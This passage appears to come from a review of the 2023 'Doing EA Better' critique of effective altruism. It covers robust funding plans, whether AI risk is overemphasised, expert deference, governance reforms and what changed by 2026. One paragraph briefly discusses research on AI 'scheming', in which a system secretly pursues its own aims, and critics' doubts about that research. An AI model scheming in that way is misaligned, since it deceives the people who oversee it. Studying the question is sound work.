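ConcernedEAs argue that if the estimates are this uncertain, funders should stop looking for the single best use of their money, because a plan chosen that way does best only if their information and assumptions are correct. They should prefer a robust plan, which does reasonably well even if those are wrong. "Doing EA Better" cites planning for the Colorado River and the Dutch "Room for the River" programme as cases where planners prepared for many possible futures.

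In this invented example, a funder can either spend everything on the danger it thinks most likely to cause a catastrophe or divide the money among several dangers and general resilience. The numbers represent how much good each plan would do.

| Plan | The funder is right about the main danger | The main danger is another known one | The main danger is one nobody listed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concentrate | 100 | 5 | 0 |
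| Spread | 60 | 50 | 30 |

If the funder assigns these three possibilities probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, concentrating has an expected value of 71, compared with 55 for spreading. If it assigns them 40%, 40% and 20%, spreading has the higher expected value, 50 against 42. The worst outcome from spreading is also much better, at 30 rather than 0.

"Doing EA Better" claims that even people who strongly agree with the movement's current priorities should favour a more robust approach, given the uncertainty. The table doesn't support this for someone who only wants the highest expected value. They may be unsure whether the right figure is 50% or 90%, but if their average is 70%, they will still concentrate their grants. They might change their mind if they thought their estimate was too high or cared especially about avoiding the worst outcomes. Spreading their grants can also be better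 by their own standard, because the first grants in a neglected area often achieve more than the hundredth in a crowded one.

Holden Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy worked on many causes, but saw no reason to spread its money over more existential risks, given its view of how large and how neglected each one was. He relied on this view in his answer, but "Doing EA Better" had argued that it might be wrong.

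### What the authors said about AI

ConcernedEAs did not dismiss the danger from AI. Several of them worked on it, and they wrote in a footnote that they "just question why it is given such a huge emphasis". Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks went mainly to AI and engineered pandemics, and both its staff and the wider movement seemed to treat AI as by far the main issue. ConcernedEAs suspected that doubtful forecasts, the ranking method, and donors' and members' own interests had inflated its importance.

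The movement's largest donors made their fortunes in technology and cryptocurrency. ConcernedEAs noted that AI is the threat most interesting to people who got rich from computers, and that an existential catastrophe is one of the few events that could harm the very wealthy. Members also had reasons to favour a focus on AI risk, since it meant that donors should pay philosophers and computer scientists well to work on problems from their favourite science fiction. Few members supported a ban on projects to build human-level AI, though ConcernedEAs saw signs that this reluctance was fading. They granted that the match between beliefs and interests could be a coincidence.

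Halstead thought the theory didn't fit the facts. The movement had persuaded two billionaires, and a third had believed in it before he became rich, but the great majority of billionaires gave their money to other things. Longtermists also wanted to slow down AI and some virus research, which would hurt investors in AI and biotechnology. The authors conceded that they had neglected culture. They said that much of the movement's outlook came from the technology industry around San Francisco and that this could influence its priorities without any pressure from donors. Halstead still saw no sign that the movement's causes helped people in technology more than anyone else.

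Later events complicate his argument. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe and then argue that they must build powerful AI quickly, before someone less responsible does. Concern about AI can therefore be useful to an AI company. Whether it serves investors depends on the remedy. A ban would cost them a great deal, while a safety team that reassures customers and regulators might make them money. Donors' interests are a reason to check the case for AI risk carefully, but the risk could be large even if believing in it suits them.

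One commenter disagreed that the movement overemphasised AI risk and suspected that in a few years it would feel it had invested too little in AI safety, "given how fast it's developing". Another expected the movement to regret taking the wrong approaches, such as helping OpenAI and not opposing the development of more capable systems. The first commenter agreed that this had been a mistake.

The commenter was right about the speed. AI advanced very quickly after 2023, and safety research, which most academics had until recently considered fringe, became popular in computer science departments. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Since January 2024 Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". The movement's early interest in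 AI now looks far-sighted, which weakens the suggestion that it overrated the subject. But these developments do not show that the money went to the right projects, which was the point of the reply about OpenAI.

### Which experts count?

ConcernedEAs accused the movement of picking experts who agree with it. They said members cite Stuart Russell's credentials when Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But when Tim Lenton or Johan Rockström, whom the authors consider comparably eminent in climate and Earth-system science, give the same warning about their field, members ignore or even ridicule them, they wrote. The authors did not all agree with Lenton and Rockström, but they objected to the double standard.

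Halstead replied that he was following climate economists, the only experts who try to add up the total costs of climate change. ConcernedEAs answered that economic models are least reliable in the extreme cases that matter here, when one failure sets off others. They also said that Halstead demanded a level of confidence about climate catastrophe that nobody demands about AI.

Halstead replied that all the economists' models show people richer in 2100 than today despite warming. Even the most pessimistic study he knew of, an outlier, projected a rise in income per person of roughly 750% in its middle case with 5°C of warming, and a 5% chance that the rise would be only about 400%. He asked for a formal model in which 3–4°C of warming causes the global food system to collapse. He also accused "Doing EA Better" of selectivity for urging deference to experts while dismissing climate economists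 and the mainstream view of intelligence.

Another commenter praised Halstead's report on climate change for its summary of standard models, but found that it mostly stopped at 2100 and often treated the possible routes to catastrophe perfunctorily.

"Doing EA Better" was right that the standards for climate change and AI differ, since nobody has a well-tested model of how AI would cause extinction. The difference may be partly justified. Scientists have studied warming for decades and know a good deal about its physical limits, so their failure to find a likely route to extinction is evidence against one. There is no comparable research on AI systems more capable than people, so the lack of a model is weaker evidence that they won't cause extinction. That would be a reason to worry more about AI, but it is also a reason to be less confident in any particular estimate of the risk.

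"Doing EA Better" claimed that neuroscience shows the value of "holistic" thinking, and cited Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist who wrote *The Master and His Emissary*, a book about the two halves of the brain. A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive science thought it would be hard to find a leading American cognitive scientist who took the book seriously as science, and worried that the authors had picked someone they liked. Advice to read widely and defer to specialists does not solve this problem, because outsiders can't easily tell which specialists to trust.

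Another commenter argued that if the movement had deferred to machine-learning researchers, it would have ignored AI safety. But Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, wrote that he agreed with most of the essay, including its complaint that the movement undervalues expertise and overvalues "value-alignment".

Effective altruists cite the moderate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as evidence that warming will not end humanity. "Doing EA Better" called it very unlikely that a similar panel on AI, working by consensus, would take a position "anything like as extreme" as that of most prominent effective altruists.

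The closest thing to a test came in January 2025, when about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full International AI Safety Report, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. They reported that experts disagreed about the danger of people losing control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, instructed to summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The guess in "Doing EA Better" fits the 2025 report, though a body that works this way would probably avoid an extreme position whatever the truth was.

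Individual researchers' views are closer to the movement's than the guess implies. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, had estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. These are subjective probabilities of the kind ConcernedEAs distrust. They can't establish the size of the risk, but they show that many specialists outside the movement share its concern.

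### AI safety and the universities

The complaint about insularity has held up better than the one about AI's importance. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, AI companies and non-profits now do much of the safety research that universities might have done. This is partly because of cost, as training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Academic publishing is also slow for the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years elsewhere.

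Many researchers therefore post their results online before review, some of them on LessWrong, the Rationalist site. This is tempting because academic review in computer science is often bad, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. But when David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, they gave less flattering reasons. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were busy, and that nobody wanted to do it.

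ConcernedEAs warned about reinventing the wheel, and academics now make the same complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how an AI model produces its answers by examining its internal parts. Transformer reports that language-processing researchers are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability rarely engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "rediscover" existing methods.

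Critics have also questioned research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. They compare it to studies from about 50 years ago that seemed to show apes learning human language, because enthusiastic researchers had read too much into the animals' behaviour. Most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon, and the critics fear that this group will over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

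## What reforms did it propose, why were they resisted, and what changed afterwards?

"Doing EA Better" argues that recruiting more varied people would achieve little if the same few leaders kept making the decisions. Its last part is therefore about power, and it led to the longest arguments in the comments.

### An informal centre

Effective altruism has no chief executive or formal hierarchy, but *Doing EA Better* argued that a small, unaccountable group ran most of it. Open Philanthropy had launched or scaled up almost every organisation in the movement, and many smaller grantmakers depended on it too. A few people controlled admission to the main conferences. MacAskill and a handful of others sat on the boards of many of the major institutions, and many of the most powerful people were current or former friends, flatmates or partners.

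People also moved between funders and the organisations they funded. Luke Muehlhauser left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Less than two years later Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, and its donations to the institute eventually passed $14 million. "Doing EA Better" accused nobody of malpractice. It also noted that in August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed several grants to its grantmakers' housemates and friends. The fund promised stricter rules but then seemed to stop publishing these disclosures.

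A larger case came up in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, where Nathan Young (2023) asked Forum users to suggest reforms and vote on them. One user, Muireall, pointed to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy at the time and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister and joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy had disclosed all this. Muireall wanted institutions to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, so that nobody had to judge how suspicious each case was, but did not call the grant unprincipled.

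In a field this small, grantmakers will know many applicants, so these ties don't show that the grants were bad. But because of them, an outsider can't simply assume that a grantmaker is fair.

The main example of unaccountable power in "Doing EA Better" was MacAskill's attempt to broker a deal between Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk over the purchase of Twitter. Bankman-Fried had promised his fortune to the movement, yet apparently only he and MacAskill discussed whether this was a good use of it. The critique asked what a members' assembly would have decided, but Bankman-Fried still owned the money and could have ignored any vote. The critique also proposed that donors commit much of their wealth to trusts under the movement's control, which would have mattered more here than an assembly.

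### What the authors wanted

"Doing EA Better" set deadlines for its reforms, counted from January 2023. Within six months, institutions were to publish how they made decisions, list all their funding sources and amounts, and set up legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers. Within a year, they were to arrange independent audits and create a democratic way to change their constitutions.

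"Doing EA Better" proposed that, within three years, the large funders should split into smaller independent bodies and institutions should decide their strategy, funding and hiring policies democratically. Within five years, the movement would make its funding decisions collectively, and each institution would halve its reliance on money from EA sources and technology billionaires. To do this without shrinking, an organisation that gets $9 million of its $10 million annual budget from such sources would have to increase its other income from $1 million to $5.5 million a year.

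Some proposals had no deadline. Members would elect leaders and could recall them. Researchers would wait about five years before joining a body that had funded them, and grantmakers would wait as long before joining one they had funded. "Doing EA Better" was more tentative about publishing the minutes of grantmakers' meetings and about awarding some money by lottery among applications that passed a basic check.

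"Doing EA Better" took many of its proposed reforms, including the five-year plan for collective funding, from an earlier list by Zoe Cremer, co-author of "Democratising Risk". It complained that the movement's leaders had rejected even small experiments of this kind with little explanation.

### How a random assembly would work

Cremer's plan begins with small pots of money in a "safe" cause area, each distributed by a different method. One method is a sortition assembly, for which organisers draw a random sample of members, adjusted if necessary to be representative. Those selected hear evidence from specialists, discuss it and vote on how to divide the pot. In a parallel experiment, random samples of members would review the decisions of an existing grant committee. "Doing EA Better" cited Ireland and Mongolia as countries where similar assemblies had helped settle major political questions.

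Random selection makes it harder for an organised group to take over. Suppose 5,000 people are eligible and 200 others join only to gain control of the money. A randomly selected assembly of 50 would include about two of them on average (50 × 200 ÷ 5,200). In an open vote where a tenth of the genuine members took part and all 200 infiltrators did, the infiltrators would cast 29% of the votes (200 ÷ 700). But if nine in ten genuine members refused to serve in the assembly and every infiltrator accepted, infiltrators would fill about 29% of its seats too, so organisers would have to pay people for their time or otherwise persuade them to serve.

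### Who counts as a member?

Halstead imagined effective altruists voting on how to spend Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 billion. He argued that so much money would attract people with other priorities, and that excluding them would seem undemocratic. He predicted that spending on engineered pandemics, AI and farm animals would fall close to zero.

ConcernedEAs replied that they had never proposed giving a vote to anyone who asked. Voters might have to keep a giving pledge for some years, work for an EA organisation, organise a local group or take an active part in conferences. Hardly anyone would spend years doing that for a tiny chance of a seat in an assembly that advised on part of one fund. This reply answers the worry about infiltrators, but it defends a much smaller proposal than the essay's demand that the movement make its funding decisions collectively within five years.

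Another commenter objected to any test of membership, because it would tell some people that they were not "A Real EA". The commenter also thought that arguments for political democracy didn't transfer well to effective altruism. Citizens deserve a vote because governments rule them and they know their own needs, whereas effective altruism doesn't rule its members and is supposed to serve other people.

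That is a good reply to anyone who says members have a right to decide. "Doing EA Better" relied more on the claim that groups make better decisions, which a trial could test. Halstead suggested letting members run a single fund and seeing whether anyone gave to it. He would not give to it himself, and he doubted that Moskovitz would. But his test would measure donors' confidence, and a fund could choose good grants without having that confidence. When a commenter named Dustin raised the danger of organised voting, ConcernedEAs asked what result from a small experiment would count as success. What to try first was the 	question on which ConcernedEAs and Halstead came closest to agreeing.

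They also disagreed about whether democratic organisations work. Halstead noted that nearly all companies and most charities have bosses, and that workers who share control have a reason not to expand, since each newcomer dilutes their influence. The authors cited Wikipedia, open-source software and Mondragon, a large group of Spanish cooperatives. Ozzie Gooen, who was interested in more experiments, knew of very few start-ups or hedge funds that used deliberative methods, although they have strong incentives to make good decisions. Another commenter gave the example of Bridgewater, a very large hedge fund that weights employees' votes by their "believability". Its founder, Ray Dalio, has said he generally accepts the result even when he disagrees. Bridgewater's system is more like the Forum's weighted karma than the equal votes the authors wanted on the Forum.

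### Donors can leave

The lawyer who had accepted only a free book from the movement, and who called themselves a "moderate EA reformer", made the most practical objection. The lawyer argued that leaders had power because Moskovitz and Tuna had given it to them. If the couple dismissed Open Philanthropy's staff and followed the lawyer's advice instead, the lawyer would become immensely influential overnight, even if that was an unwise decision. Members couldn't force donors to hand over that power, and if one organisation refused a donor's money on principle, another would take it.

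The lawyer also asked why effective altruists should meet a standard that nobody applied to the Gates Foundation or World Vision. The lawyer believed that adopting all the reforms would replace the movement with a new one, "Democratic Altruism", in which whoever controlled voter registration would control the money. They thought the new movement might be worth having, but saw no reason to dismantle the old one to create it.

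Making a related point, Buck Shlegeris joked that Open Philanthropy could reduce groupthink by giving half its money to a randomly chosen Frenchman, which he said would be a terrible idea. Sharing power with people who disagree provides a check on one's own mistakes, but it also means giving up control of some of the money. He thought the essay had barely discussed how to weigh the benefit against the loss.

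"Doing EA Better" conceded that structural reform needed the consent of the people who held power, and its chapter on governance ended with an appeal to them. Some of its proposals need much less consent than others. A funder can publish its rules or ask a random panel to review last year's grants without giving up any authority. Splitting Open Philanthropy would require a larger concession and might change less, because several small funders that all depended on the same couple would still lose their money at the same time.

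### Would it still be effective altruism?

Halstead predicted that the reforms would turn the movement into another branch of left-wing environmentalism, which already had far more money. Another commenter thought two of the reforms contradicted each other, because an organisation that hired many outsiders and then let its staff run it might no longer be an EA organisation. Someone else replied that no organisation had to adopt both, and that one that did could require large majorities for some decisions or let its board step in.

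ConcernedEAs replied that few of them identified as left-wing environmentalists. They asked whether Halstead wanted the movement to be distinctive for its own sake or as good as possible. The movement, they said, could change how it made decisions and still focus on impact, compare causes and use numbers.

"Doing EA Better" was right that a voting procedure has no inherent political leaning. But it also asked members to engage with critiques of capitalism and postcolonial critiques of Western academia, and to look for the movement's links to reactionary politics. It made no comparable requests from a right-wing perspective. One commenter imagined a party allied with effective altruism pleading for AI safety laws in 2040 while the other party opposed them because of who was asking. The case for audits, disclosure and assemblies did not depend on these political requests, which gave opponents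 a reason to reject the whole list.

The blogger Ozy Brennan published another critique, complaining that "Doing EA Better" overlooked the movement's work on animals and poverty, and that many of its best criticisms were shallow by its own definition. Ozy also thought that it overstated what science had established, that critics could hardly avoid some consequences for their careers, and that it was unclear how the reformed movement would work. Ansgar and a co-author, Emil, answered the critique heading by heading in March 2023.

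Ansgar and Emil replied that "Doing EA Better" had said it was mainly describing longtermists, and that good practice among animal advocates was a reason to spread it. They found the plan for restructuring organisations "rather clear", but admitted they hadn't read enough to answer on the science. They also made the good point that Cremer and Kemp seemed to have received little support until their dispute became public. Public praise comes too late to help critics when they need it most, while they are still unsure of their argument.

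### The missing theory of change

Shlegeris wrote that the essay lacked a theory of change, an account of how an action is supposed to achieve its intended result. He said that nobody able to carry out the reforms had chosen to, and he thought this was because most of the reforms weren't very good.

He considered several ways the essay might work. To persuade leaders, the authors would have to find out why they disagreed and answer their reasons. To pressure leaders through members, the authors would have to win over people the leaders wanted to hire or work with. They could also raise money and start rival organisations, which he said he would admire. He did not expect leaders to carry out members' wishes merely because members had them, since most leaders saw their job as doing good, not representing a community. He admitted that some organisations had implied otherwise, and called that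 bad behaviour.

The user weeatquince objected that Shlegeris was asking unpaid critics to try harder and be more polite, when salaried people should be doing the work of listening. Weeatquince said that such a reply would discourage other critics and had already made them less inclined to write themselves. Shlegeris answered that he would consider this a good outcome and would prefer the Forum without weeatquince's critical writing.

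Someone else asked how critics could answer leaders' reasons when the leaders hadn't published them. Shlegeris had said he had considered these arguments for years and rejected them, but at first he didn't explain why. He later conceded that this might have been a mistake, because some readers had never seen the counterarguments. His advice was sound for anyone who wanted to change a particular organisation, but outsiders could follow it only if insiders explained their reasons.

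### Attempts to be more specific

On 27 January 2023, Jason (2023) argued in *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* that debates about governance had often been unhelpful because the ideas were too vague. He suggested raising a modest sum to pay people to develop them. Jason is probably the lawyer who had mentioned drafting a very similar post.

Young had tried a simpler method on the day he linked to the essay. He thought leaders would respond better to a short list with a clear signal of support, so he asked for one reform per comment. Among the leading suggestions, Muireall's proposal on conflicts of interest scored highest, with 62 points. A single searchable database of grants received 39. Nick Whitaker suggested that the central organisations make no major reforms for six months, the opposite of what "Doing EA Better" proposed, and his comment received 18.

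Jaime Sevilla's suggestion that organisations name every source of more than $100,000 got only 16, although it was milder than the version in "Doing EA Better". Sevilla thought it would help prevent fraud and show how many groups relied on the same donor. Ivy Mazzola replied that the main funders already published their grants, and that a list of donors would mostly help readers shame organisations.

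Another popular idea, with 43 points, was a fund that used quadratic funding, a way of matching donations that favours projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total to get a score. A hundred people who give $1 each produce a score of 10,000 (100²), while one person who gives $100 produces a score of 100 (10²). The organiser then divides the matching money in proportion to the scores.

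The votes also depended heavily on wording. A user called titotal noted that voters disagreed with "EA institutions should select for diversity with respect to hiring" by a net 21 points, but agreed by 27 that organisations should aim to be less politically and demographically homogenous. Jason explained that the first sounded like a policy with downsides, while the second was a goal that people could pursue in many ways. Wording would affect any referendum in the same way, which is an argument for assemblies, where members have time to ask what a proposal means.

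### What had changed by 2026

A week after publication, the authors reported that very senior members had emailed them and were willing to discuss concrete actions. Later in 2023, Julia Wise, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Gooen ran a project on reforms that organisations might adopt after FTX's collapse, including rules on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. Wise and Gooen could recommend changes but not impose them.

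The largest structural change was at Effective Ventures, the legal umbrella over the Centre, 80,000 Hours and other projects. MacAskill left its board in 2023. That December it announced a settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate and, in the same statement, a plan to turn its projects into independent organisations. This reduced the overlap between boards that "Doing EA Better" had criticised. But in 2024 Effective Ventures' American and British boards chose Zachary Robinson, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then run Effective Ventures' American arm, as the Centre's chief executive. In 2025 the Centre began merging with EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund.

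Open Philanthropy did not split up. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now also advises other donors, which may slowly make the movement less dependent on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That dependence was clear in 2024, when their foundation stopped funding several areas, including wild animal welfare, and the affected groups had to look for money elsewhere.

Members did get to vote on some small sums. Since 2023 the Forum has held a yearly Donation Election, in which users whose accounts were created before a certain date vote on how to divide tens of thousands of dollars among charities. In 2024 the grantmaking site Manifund ran a $200,000 quadratic funding round for community projects.

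| Proposal | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish funding sources and decision procedures | July 2023 | Left to each organisation |
| Protect whistleblowers | July 2023 | Left to each organisation, with advice from Wise and Gooen |
| Split up the large funders | January 2026 | Not done |
| Run institutions democratically | January 2026 | Not done at the main organisations |
| Make funding decisions collectively | January 2028 | Small votes only |
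| Halve reliance on EA and technology-billionaire money | January 2028 | Some new donors, but Coefficient Giving still dominates |

FTX explains the break-up of Effective Ventures and Wise and Gooen's project better than the essay does. The Forum's list of posts that link to *Doing EA Better* does not include the announcement of either one, or any announcement of the Donation Election. The essay may still have influenced people privately, as the emails suggest.

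"Doing EA Better" visibly influenced debate. Within a week of its publication, someone used it to argue that grantmakers should have applications peer-reviewed, as public science funders do. In an April 2025 poll, Forum users voted on whether members should elect some of the movement's leaders. In March 2026, a post called "Getting it right: Criticism" linked to the essay.
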